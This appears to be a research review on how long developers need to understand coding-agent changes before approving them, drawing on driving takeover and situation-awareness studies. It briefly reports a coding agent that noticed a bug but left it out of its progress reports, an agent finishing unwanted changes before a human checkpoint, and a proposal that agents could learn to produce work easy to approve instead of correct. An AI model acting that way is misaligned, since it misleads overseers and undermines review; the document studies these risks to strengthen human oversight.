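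Twenty of the 32 participants said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code," one of them explained. But people in this group still tended to glance at the prompt or the labelled lines for obvious mistakes. The other 12 adjusted their criteria to the mistakes they expected an AI to make. Those who trusted AI more looked for poor style and inconsistency with the rest of the code, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logical errors. One test manager said he paid little attention to AI-generated code unless he had time to spare, yet he looked longer at the labelled passages.

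Participants also read complexity differently depending on who wrote the code. A game developer said that when a person writes strangely complex code, he assumes they had a reason for the effort, but the same code from an AI strikes him as odd. Owen might likewise question the key inside the retry loop sooner than he would have questioned a colleague's. But he might not become suspicious at all, because the line isn't complex and looks like something a careful programmer might have written.

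### How reviewers used the prompt

The researchers had put the prompt in the label mainly for realism, but 14 participants said they used the prompt in their reviews. Five treated it as a requirement, seven as documentation, and two as both.

Reviewers who treated the prompt as a requirement checked whether the AI had produced what it was asked for. They looked back and forth between the prompt and the code. When the two didn't match, they sometimes couldn't tell which was wrong, and one participant asked the supposed author whether the difference was intended. Those who treated the prompt as documentation generally read it first to learn what the code was for, then looked back at it less often while reading the code. Some also reviewed the prompt itself. One software developer commented that it was unclear and that unclear prompts usually lead an AI to make things up.

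Ruth's prompt could mislead Owen if he used it as a requirement. She asked for retries of failed charges, and the code retries failed charges, so the two match. If he used the prompt as documentation, he would learn the purpose of the change quickly, but he would still have to notice that "failed" can include a payment that went through. The developer who criticised the unclear prompt came closest to asking the question that would expose the fault.

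Every label in Khojah and colleagues' experiment included a prompt, so some of the extra time reviewers spent on labelled code may reflect the effort of comparing it with the prompt, as well as any distrust of AI. The label as a whole caused the difference, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it would remain if the label named only the tool.

### Minutes needed for a real agent change

None of these studies measured how many minutes a person needs to understand a real multi-file change written by a coding agent. SmartBear, Kemerer and Paulk did their work years before such agents existed. Rigby and colleagues timed real reviews but didn't test what the reviewers had understood. Khojah and colleagues used short, human-written files and removed the connections to other files, which Owen would have the most to learn about.

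To measure how long a careful reading takes, researchers would have to record when the reviewer understands the change, regardless of when they approve it. They could give reviewers a real change written by an agent, along with access to the whole codebase, and interrupt them at intervals to ask what happens when a reply goes missing and how many customers it could affect. The time reviewers need before they can answer correctly would probably vary widely, and some might never be able to by reading alone.

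## How long do people need to regain awareness in other automated systems?

Driving researchers study how quickly people come to understand what is happening on the road by showing them traffic for a set number of seconds, stopping the picture and asking what was around the car. Carmakers need this information because a car that drives itself only under certain conditions must sometimes hand control to a person who hasn't been watching the road. The results may not apply to programmers, but the experiments show how researchers can measure understanding as it develops.

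### How a car hands back control

Suppose Owen is reading a newspaper while his car drives itself along the motorway at 70 miles an hour. The car has conditional automation, which means it monitors the road and Owen can do other things, provided he takes over when it alerts him. Roadworks ahead have covered the lane markings that the car needs to steer, so it has reached a system limit, a situation its automation can't handle.

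The car sounds a tone and may start to slow down. Owen's time budget runs from the tone to the point where the automation can no longer drive. He looks up, puts the newspaper aside, takes hold of the wheel, and steers or brakes. His takeover time ends with that first deliberate input. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint count an input as deliberate when the steering wheel has turned more than two degrees or the brake pedal has moved past 10%. Other researchers end takeover time as soon as the driver's hands are back on the wheel. Liang and colleagues don't use that definition because reaching for the wheel is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time in every situation.

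The first four averages below come from a simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, in which distracted drivers had to avoid a stationary obstacle. The last row comes from other simulator studies.

| Step | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| Eyes leave the other task | 0.5 seconds |
| Hands reach the wheel | 1.5 seconds |
| First deliberate steering or braking | 2.1 seconds with a 5-second budget, 2.9 with a 7-second budget |
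| First look in a mirror | About 3 seconds |
| Fully stable control of the car | Up to 20 or 40 seconds |

By these averages, drivers begin to steer or brake at about the time they first check a mirror, or slightly before.

### Seconds to the first input

Zhang and colleagues gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Each average covers one group of drivers in one set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of that range reflects what researchers asked drivers to do. In the study with the longest average, the car announced the handover with a 60-second countdown, and drivers used about a third of it. In another study, drivers who only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds.

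Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they had already taken over once in the same experiment. Drivers also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual request. Age had no consistent effect. Takeovers can also take longer in dense traffic. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

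Almost all of these studies used driving simulators. Favarò and colleagues instead collected reports of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from these figures, less than half of Zhang's mean, and warn against assuming that simulator results apply on the road.

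Takeover time also depends on how much time drivers have. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton, in which average takeover times rose with the time budget:

| Time budget | Average takeover time |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Takeover times measured in emergencies therefore show how quickly people can act under pressure, but people may take much longer when they can choose their pace. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on this difference between drivers' ability and motivation to take over.

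*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports how long drivers took to resume control when there was no emergency. In a simulator at 70 miles an hour, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the automation until the car asked them to take over. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. They were slower and less consistent when they had been reading.

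### Why the average is a poor time budget

Takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that most drivers respond within a few seconds of one another while a few take far longer. This is because response times can't fall below zero but have no comparable upper limit. The slow drivers pull the mean above the median, the time by which half of the drivers have responded. In 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically about 12% higher than the median.

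Suppose ten drivers need 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 9 and 25 seconds to take back control of an automated car. These invented times have a mean of 6 seconds. Allowing 6 seconds would be enough for eight of the drivers, but the ninth would take control 3 seconds too late and the tenth 19 seconds too late. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels almost 600 metres in 19 seconds. Allowing the median time, 3.5 seconds, would be too little for half the group.

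Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a set of slides about the same research, that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages in Zhang's collection suggest. They describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times, so a designer who wants to prevent collisions has to plan for the slowest drivers. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton similarly urged designers to accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

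Adding the same few seconds to every average takeover time wouldn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in situations where the average was longer. A margin that is long enough for nearly every driver on an empty road could be too short for many more drivers in a situation where takeovers are slower.

### What drivers know when they act

Takeover time measures when a driver acts, but a driver can brake without knowing whether another car is close behind. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) tested how quickly people learn what is around them. Its 34 participants watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from the middle lane. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. When the screen went black, participants placed cars on a view of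 the road from above to show where the others had been, and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or moving at the same speed.

The participants learned different facts at different rates:

| What the participant had to reproduce | When longer clips stopped helping |
|---|---|
| Position across the road (roughly, the lane) | 3 seconds |
| Number of cars | 7 seconds |
| Exact positions | 12 seconds |
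| Relative speeds | Still improving at 20 seconds |

People take longest to judge speed because they must infer it from movement, and they can't follow a car until they have found it. The eye-tracking data are consistent with this, as participants first divided their attention about equally between the road and the mirrors, then looked around less as they moved from finding cars to following them.

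To check that the longer clips weren't simply easier, the researchers split the participants into two groups. Both groups saw the same final traffic scene, but one group's clip started earlier. For 23 of the 24 scenes, the group with the longer clip judged speeds more accurately.

People's sense of readiness was a poor guide to what they knew. In a pilot study, seven people watched similar clips and pressed a key when they felt safe to take over. They generally considered 12 seconds enough, but in the main experiment, participants' estimates of speed were still improving after 12 seconds. Participants who said they had needed more time generally did no worse than those who said they had enough, although a group of about 30 is too small to rule out a weak connection.

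Lu and colleagues warn that they may have underestimated the time drivers need. Their participants were young people at an engineering university, who probably had better spatial skills than most drivers. They were also alert, had no other task to put aside and knew that questions would follow. The other cars in the study never changed lane or speed. But a driver doesn't always need to know where every car is, and can often ignore one far behind.

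*Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) later tested whether people can choose the right action without this overall picture. Some of the clips now included a stopped car in the participant's lane. Participants chose between steering left, steering right, braking and doing nothing, and then reconstructed the scene. In clips where a car in the left lane meant they had to steer right, they chose correctly 90 times, but in 31% of those cases their reconstruction had no car nearby in the left lane.

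Some of them may have made a lucky choice. Others may have seen the car and forgotten it, because they had up to 15 seconds to choose an action and rate the danger before the reconstruction began. Still, a correct action is weak evidence that a driver understood the whole scene. Knowledge of the cars' speeds took longest to acquire, and across all the clips, people who judged speeds more accurately made better decisions, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. Decisions were not noticeably better among people who counted or positioned the cars more accurately.

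When people had very little time, a danger ahead could stop them from looking elsewhere. At the end of the one-second clips, 48% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror when the road ahead was clear, compared with 10% when it was blocked. Owen might brake hard for a stopped car without knowing that a lorry was right behind him.

Other experiments tested whether drivers noticed hazards that are harder to see than a stopped car because they haven't yet developed, such as a place where a pedestrian might step into the road. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) had drivers in a simulator do another task for more than a minute without looking up. Then, 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before they reached a hidden hazard, a tone told them to take over. A group that drove the whole way themselves detected nearly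 40% more hazards than the group with 4 seconds' warning. Drivers who took over needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate hazards as well as the group that had driven the whole way.

Lu and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Vlakveld and colleagues, who had 50 people play a tablet game while a simulated car drove for them. The drive included eight hidden hazards, none of which turned into an emergency. Drivers with 4 seconds' notice looked at 29% of the hazards on average, and those with 6 seconds' notice looked at 47%, still missing more than half. The experiment had no group that drove throughout, so it doesn't show how many hazards drivers would have missed anyway. Samuel's comparison group makes the 8-second figure easier to interpret. A driver can also look at a hazard, such as a parked van, without considering who might walk out from behind it.

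The 8 seconds also varies between people. Samuel's participants were young, and Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) report in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* that experience shortens the time. Experienced drivers have a better idea of where to look first.

Some things are also harder to see than others, even for experts. Lu, Coster and de Winter cite a study in which radiologists examined X-ray images for either a quarter of a second or as long as they liked. They detected 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones in a quarter of a second. Unlimited time raised those rates to 98% and 74%, so it helped more with the subtle cancers.

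### An equation for growing awareness

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017), in *Modelling the Dynamics of Driver Situation Awareness in Automated Driving*, proposed an equation for how awareness grows after a warning. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

**awareness = A × R × (1 − e^(−B × R × t))**

Here *t* is the number of seconds since the warning, and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. *R* is the greatest visual effort the driver can make divided by the effort the scene demands, so a busier road makes *R* smaller. Researchers estimate the constants *A* and *B* from data.

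When the warning sounds, *t* is zero, so the part in brackets and awareness are both zero. As time passes, the part in brackets approaches 1 and awareness levels off at *A* × *R*, with each second adding less than the one before. Because *R* appears twice, a busy road both makes the driver regain awareness more slowly and lowers the level they eventually reach.

The researchers tested the shape of this curve on the clips with four or six cars. They measured how far each participant's count was from the true number of cars, as a proportion of that number. For the two kinds of clip together, the best-fitting curve was approximately:

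**error = 0.053 + 0.180 × e^(−0.510 × t)**

After 7 seconds, the last term has shrunk to 0.005, which gives an error of 0.058, or about 6%. The separate curves for four and six cars show how much the amount of traffic matters:

| Viewing time | Error with four cars | Error with six cars | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 13% | 18% | 16% |
| 3 seconds | 4% | 13% | 9% |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 9% | 6% |
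| 20 seconds | 2% | 7% | 5% |

With six cars, participants were off by about one car after one second and by a little under half a car, on average, after 20 seconds. According to the fitted curves, the part of the error that longer viewing can remove halves every 0.8 seconds with four cars. With six cars, it takes 2.1 seconds to halve, about two and a half times as long, and an error of 7% would remain however long the clip lasted.

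These figures describe only how well people count cars. A curve for relative speed would rise much more slowly, because participants were still improving at 20 seconds. Each curve also has three adjustable constants and is fitted to averages for only six clip lengths, which makes a good fit easier to get. The fit supports the idea that awareness rises quickly and then levels off, but it doesn't test whether *R* works as the equation says. Lu and colleagues say that the model needs further verification and that a different function might fit the data better.

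### How much warning to give

A car that waits until Owen needs to steer has waited too long. Liang and colleagues recommend choosing the time budget as follows:

**time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer**

The buffer is extra time that the designer adds in advance to allow for a wrong prediction and to let the driver complete the manoeuvre without rushing. If the car predicts that Owen will need 4 seconds because he is reading, and the buffer is 6 seconds, it must alert him 10 seconds before it reaches the roadworks. At 70 miles an hour, it has to detect them from more than 300 metres away, which may be beyond its sensors' range.

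Liang and colleagues estimated a typical buffer by subtracting takeover times from the time budgets recommended in ten studies. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. Together they add up to 8.65 seconds, close to the 8 seconds that drivers in Samuel's experiment needed to anticipate hidden hazards. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because the ten studies judged their budgets by various measures, including crashes, smooth steering and comfort.

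The 6-second figure also depends heavily on which budgets researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten studies, they recommended the longest budget they had tried or an even longer one. If Gold and colleagues had tried 9 seconds as well as 5 and 7, they might have recommended 9. An experiment that compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds gives a more direct answer. Four seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions within the limit the researchers had set.

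One time budget can't suit every driver and road. Many experiments use 7 seconds, but drivers in Gold's study still had low situation awareness with that much time, while Tanshi and Söffker found 7 seconds too long at 80 kilometres an hour and suitable at 100 to 130. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a budget that the car adjusts to the situation. The car has to predict the takeover time before it requests a takeover, using signals such as the traffic, the position of the driver's hands and feet, and where the driver is looking. Because drivers take longer when they have a longer budget, the prediction also has to account for the budget that the car is about to set.

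Liang and colleagues draw the relationship between time budget and outcome as an upside-down U, because a budget can be too short or too long. There is good evidence that short budgets lead to worse outcomes. In one experiment, few drivers with 2 seconds' notice got past a hazard safely, while drivers with 5 or 8 seconds did much better. In Gold's study, drivers braked and steered more abruptly with 5 seconds' notice than with 7.

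The evidence for the right side of the curve is weaker. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable because longer ones didn't make driving much safer. Other researchers warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, or let their attention drift again before anything happens. But in another study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues' curve combines safety, comfort and efficiency, and they expect safety to stay high at longer budgets while the other two decline. They drew the curve from earlier research without measuring it, and they describe the experiments still needed.

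### When people have minutes

Some automated vehicles have nobody in the driver's seat. If a delivery van blocks a narrow street, such a vehicle can stop and call a remote operator in a control centre. Clare Mutzenich's doctoral thesis is about these operators' situation awareness. Their position differs from Owen's in two ways that affect how long they need to understand the situation.

Owen knows which road he is on and can feel how fast the car is going, even while he reads. A remote operator may have been helping a different vehicle in another town a moment earlier. She has to work out from camera images where this vehicle is, why it has stopped and whether anyone is standing beside it. She starts with less knowledge than Owen, so she is likely to need longer.

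If the vehicle has stopped, the remote operator can spend a minute looking around before she sends a command, though the wait annoys passengers and blocks the street. If the vehicle is still moving when it requests help, she again has only seconds, and any delay in the video uses up part of that time.

Nuclear power plants go further in giving people time. When something goes wrong, automatic systems can shut down the reactor and start emergency cooling without waiting for anyone, which leaves the operators free to work out what has happened. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives estimates of how likely a control-room team is to have failed to diagnose a single abnormal event after a given time:

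| Time since the alarm | Estimated chance that the team has not made the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Near certainty |
| 10 minutes | 1 in 10 |
| 20 minutes | 1 in 100 |
| 30 minutes | 1 in 1,000 |

An analyst first subtracts the time needed to carry out the action from the time available. If the team must have a pump running within 25 minutes and needs 5 minutes to start it, 20 minutes remain for diagnosis, and the estimated chance of failure is 1 in 100. The figures come largely from expert judgement, and Swain and Guttmann's margins mean the true figure at 20 minutes could be ten times higher or lower.

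These estimates keep falling, whereas the error in counting six cars levelled off within seconds. This difference is plausible because a control-room team can keep looking and also consult written procedures, compare instruments and question one another's conclusions.

Even so, extra time helps little while everyone trusts a misleading signal. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled the valve to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. More than two hours passed before anyone shut a second valve to stop the leak, and by then the reactor core was badly damaged.

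## Does the comparison with automated driving hold for code review?

The tests on Ruth's change resemble the panel light at Three Mile Island, since people can take either as proof that all is well. One resemblance doesn't show that reviewers behave like plant operators or drivers, though. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Coding agents do the work that developers used to do.
2. People who supervise the work lose track of it.
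3. They need time to regain awareness.
4. They can approve a change before they have regained it.

If all four premises are true, a hurried reviewer may approve a change without understanding it, and the approval will look like any other. The evidence from programmers is much better for some premises than for others.

### Two classic sources

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who then has to step in when something unusual happens, with less practice than before. Bainbridge also noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm may not have time to do this.

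Bainbridge argued from industrial experience. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of her argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made decisions in a car-navigation task with different levels of help from an expert system, a program that applies experts' rules. The system gave no help, offered advice, chose an option for the person to approve or veto, or made every decision itself. Then it failed, and participants had to decide alone.

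After the failure, people who had relied on full automation decided more slowly than people who had worked by hand. They also scored lower on comprehension but not on perception, so they had noticed the facts but understood less of what they meant. The loss was smaller when people had kept some part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to people taking in information passively instead of working with it. Similarly, Ruth could see that the key is inside the retry loop without considering what that does to a customer.

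However, choosing a route is a much smaller task than maintaining a payment service. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls the application of Bainbridge's argument to software agents "analogical rather than measured".

### What developers do while an agent works

Agents now write much of the code, but developers keep more of the work than the first premise suggests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. These developers set limits before an agent started, agreed on a plan with it and reviewed the result. One wrote the crucial code himself and let the agent build the rest around it. But they rarely watched an agent at work, and those who did mostly glanced at its log. The researchers suspect this was because the developers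 gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 experienced developers for about 40 minutes each as they worked on their own projects with their usual agents. The developers then drew diagrams of how they supervise. The researchers compared the diagrams with Thomas Sheridan's account of how people supervise systems such as autopilots, in which the supervisor monitors the system while it runs. They had to add a separate "wait" stage, because developers often left the agent alone and instructed another one, did other work or watched YouTube. They also made reviewing a separate stage, which comes after the agent has finished.

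In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), by contrast, developers tended to follow the agent live before reading its explanations and diffs. They may have watched more closely because researchers were watching them, or because agents were less familiar then.

Whether developers watch the AI write code matters for Ruth, but Owen had no chance to watch, so he can't have lost track of the work. In this respect he is closer to the remote operator who receives a call from an unfamiliar vehicle than to the driver reading a newspaper. Developers have reviewed their colleagues' changes from that position for decades. Now, though, Ruth may not have followed the work either, and may be unable to explain the code to him.

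### Do developers lose track of the code?

Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *The Vibe Paradox*, recorded what 11 students did in two 20-minute sessions. In one session, a chat assistant proposed changes that the students could apply themselves. In the other, an agent edited the files. The researchers divided each session into cycles, each running from one prompt to the next, and counted how many included reading code:

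| Project | With the chat assistant | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar codebase | 62% | 34% |
| The student's own project | 73% | 29% |

Students checked the running app more often when they used the agent, and the most common pattern was to go straight to the app after sending a prompt. If Ruth tested her change this way, her connection would probably work, so she would see a customer pay once.

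Reading less code doesn't necessarily mean understanding less, and the researchers didn't test comprehension. They do cite an experiment on building websites, in which students working with an agent ended up with a weaker grasp of their code than students working with a chatbot, and had more trouble adding to it. This is closer to direct evidence for the second premise, although the experiment didn't test experienced developers working in a codebase they have known for years.

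The evidence on professionals is mostly self-reported. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when they wanted to change something as small as a font size, they first spent quite some time understanding the agent's code. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of the codebase. Some developers work to prevent this. In the online discussions that Park and colleagues analysed, one developer read the code after each run to keep a mental model of it, and another still wrote the difficult architectural parts by hand. It therefore seems that developers who delegate work risk losing track of the code, but can reduce that risk by staying involved.

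### Shortcuts that developers take

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing an agent's work. Some treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed files and summaries for anything odd, and some simply trusted the agent when the work was unfamiliar.

The plan would have been little help with Ruth's change. A plan to "retry failed charges and send an idempotency key" is sensible, and the agent carried it out, but the fault is in a detail that isn't in the plan. An agent can also notice a problem and not report it. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compares the full records of agents' work with the reports they gave users. In one case, an agent was working on Django, a toolkit for building websites. It noticed that a password change could cause a server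 error for some users when they next visited from another device, but it didn't mention this in its progress reports.

Developers can trust an agent with work they don't know well and still read all of its code. One developer shipped a feature written in Go, a language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that "they looked legit". His review could count as careful by the measures used for inspection rates, but he admitted that he was no judge of Go.

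Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers settle for checks that seem good enough because nobody can follow everything an agent does, not because they are lazy. Interviews with 17 people can't show how common each shortcut is. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, of whom 56% said they inspect diffs, 53% said they focus on understanding the approach behind a change, and 38% said they rely on automated tests. Those answers suggest more reading than the interviews do, although respondents may overstate how much they read.

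### Following several agents at once

A driver supervises one car, but developers often run several agents at once. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 people at a research organisation who regularly did this, most often with three agents. Participants sometimes found that an agent had stopped to ask a question and had been waiting for an answer. After working in another window, one participant couldn't remember what they had asked for in the first.

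The researchers built a dashboard that helps plan the work, records each agent's progress and flags the agents that need attention. They tested it with 16 developers. Each had up to 20 minutes for six small tasks with the dashboard, and the same limit for another six without it. On average, they completed 5.7 tasks with it and 4.2 without. Their rating of how clearly they saw overall progress rose from 3.4 without the dashboard to 6.1 with it, out of 7. Their sense of being in control rose only from 3.9 to 4.3, a difference that could be due to chance.

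The dashboard showed which agents had finished, but people needed other information to judge the code. One participant who preferred to work without it said they had ended up thinking less hard. The experiment also left out code review, so it can't show whether a developer who keeps up with three agents understands any of their changes well enough to approve them.

### Approving before understanding

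The best evidence for the fourth premise is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 36 programmers, most of whom rated their own Python skills as intermediate, to have an agent write six short functions. In two of the six, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

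Tasks with a silent defect produced 71 usable results. Participants fixed the fault in 28 and handed over faulty code in the other 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They judged their own readiness no better than the drivers who thought 12 seconds of traffic was enough.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the fault, and some faults were much harder to find than others, with success rates ranging from 8% to 75% across tasks. The researchers also didn't record when participants understood the problem, so the five-minute difference doesn't show how much longer understanding takes. The third premise, that regaining awareness takes time, is plausible and fits what developers say, but nobody seems to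 have timed it.

All 36 participants had given the agent its instructions, as Ruth had. The experiment didn't test reviewers like Owen, who might do better because he wasn't involved earlier, or worse because he lacks Ruth's knowledge of the request.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that extended use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires, or, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". When agents do the work, people have fewer occasions to look for evidence and question answers, so they get less practice at judging the work and approve it more readily. If companies then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve instead of correct.

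The paper presents the training problem as a possibility and doesn't measure it. Much of its evidence on declining skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. For coding agents, it draws partly on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so the two aren't independent evidence.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the user tries to follow a plan in progress. This is a good answer for Ruth if she is supervising an agent live, but it is less convincing for Owen, who evaluates a finished diff much as he would evaluate a page.

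*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human inspection is unnecessary because agents can take over the job. It cites SWE-bench, where the share of problems agents solved rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. If agents can do the whole job, it matters less whether reviewers' skills fade. But those scores count fixes that pass tests, and the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the passing fixes from the models studied. Higher scores on such tests therefore don't show that maintainers would accept the fixes.

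A stronger reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that they treat using an agent and reviewing its work as the same activity. When Owen traces a lost reply through the retry loop, he practises the judgement they say he will lose, and he learns more about the payment service. Teams have long used code review to spread knowledge in this way. On this view, careful reviewing maintains a reviewer's skills, while careless approval combined with no longer writing code weakens them.

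Mitchell and colleagues could respond that few people stay careful when nearly every change turns out to be fine. They also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, which is compatible with the reply. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to follow reviewers for months and compare those who still write code with those who don't. The observations and experiments with agents described above lasted only a session or two.

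### How a diff differs from a road

Unlike the traffic around a driver, the 66 lines stay the same when Owen looks away, so he can stop for ten minutes and pick up where he left off. But the code can change between readings. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have altered something else. A person's check can also come too late. In a project described in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an agent finished and recorded a series of unwanted changes before the point where a person was supposed to check them. The paper recommends a barrier that the agent can't pass. The approval Owen must give before a merge is one example.

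Owen can also refuse the change, and the payment service will carry on as before. A driver approaching roadworks can't keep things as they were by declining to take over. If Owen refuses, the shop goes on losing sales to dropped connections. If the change closed a security hole that criminals were already using, waiting could be worse than merging an imperfect fix. For most changes, though, Owen can safely take another hour.

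These two differences make review easier than taking over a car. But Owen gets much less feedback. A driver who pulls out in front of a lorry learns of the mistake within seconds. If Owen approves the misplaced key, he sees no sign of the mistake until a reply goes missing, and the shop may hear about it from a customer weeks later. By then he may have approved fifty more changes and concluded that six minutes is enough.

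Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only briefly. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the fault. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The size of the drop is uncertain because the second group had only six people and the tasks differed, though a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

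Owen also needs to know far more than a driver does. The people watching traffic clips had to place at most six cars, all on the screen, whereas most of the answers Owen needs are outside the diff. Drivers rely on background knowledge too, but most of it applies on every motorway, while every codebase has its own history and unwritten rules.

### Why seconds can't become minutes

The ratio between reacting and understanding in driving studies did not give Owen enough time to review the code. Drivers in simulators make their first input after an average of 2.72 seconds and need about 8 seconds, roughly three times as long, to anticipate hidden hazards. Owen made his first comment after two minutes, so the same ratio gives six minutes. He spent six minutes in total and still missed the fault.

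Although the example is invented, the calculation would fail for a real reviewer too. A driver spends some of the seconds moving their eyes and hands, and the rest taking in a scene that is in full view. Their awareness of traffic rises quickly and then levels off. Owen's understanding may hardly change for twenty minutes and then jump when he opens the right page of documentation, or he may never open it. Changed lines of code can't be converted into an equivalent number of cars, and more driving experiments wouldn't give a team a conversion factor.

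Some findings apply to both fields, even though the numbers don't carry over. People act before they understand the situation, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether they understand it. Experience helps in both fields. In Dissanayake's experiment, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Drivers also learn where the cars are before they can judge their speeds. A reasonable guess is that reviewers similarly notice what a line does long before they can predict its effect on customers, but this still needs testing.

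### A time budget for the payment change

The shop can still plan reviews with the rule from driving, which adds a buffer to a predicted time. In the invented schedule, Owen's careful review took 75 minutes. If the shop adds 45 minutes in case he finds another program that already retries payments, he has a budget of two hours of active review. A deadline of one working day wouldn't guarantee him those two hours, since meetings could fill the day.

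A car's time budget ends when it reaches the roadworks, even if the driver doesn't yet understand the situation. The shop sets its own deadline, so it can decide what happens if Owen reaches it without an answer about lost replies. It could leave the change unmerged and give him more time, or ask someone who knows the payment company's system. If Owen approves the change because the two hours are up, his approval doesn't reflect his judgement of the code.

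Both the 75 minutes and the 45 are guesses. Besides the time reviewers typically need, nobody seems to have measured how much longer the slowest take than average, or how many never understand the change at all. Nor does anyone seem to have tested how large the buffer must be to keep missed faults below a chosen level, as driving researchers have done with collisions. It is also unknown whether allowing more time improves reviews or only delays them.

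### Questioning reviewers with the code hidden

Endsley developed a method for measuring awareness directly, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. While a pilot flies a simulator, the experimenter freezes it at an unexpected moment and blanks the displays. The pilot answers questions at all three levels, such as where the other aircraft are, which of them is a threat and what it will do next. The experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's record. The traffic clips used much the same principle by ending in a black screen.

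Researchers could interrupt code reviewers in the same way, hiding the code without warning and asking for a decision to approve or refuse. For Ruth's change, the questions after that might be:

- **Perception:** Does the service create a new key for each attempt or reuse the first one?
- **Comprehension:** A customer has paid, but the reply is lost. How many times will the service charge the card?
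- **Projection:** If the payment company responds slowly for ten minutes, what will the shop notice first?

If researchers asked reviewers to approve or reject a change before asking them what it does, they could measure how many people approve a change they can't explain. The researchers would also need to run the code themselves to score the answers against what it does.

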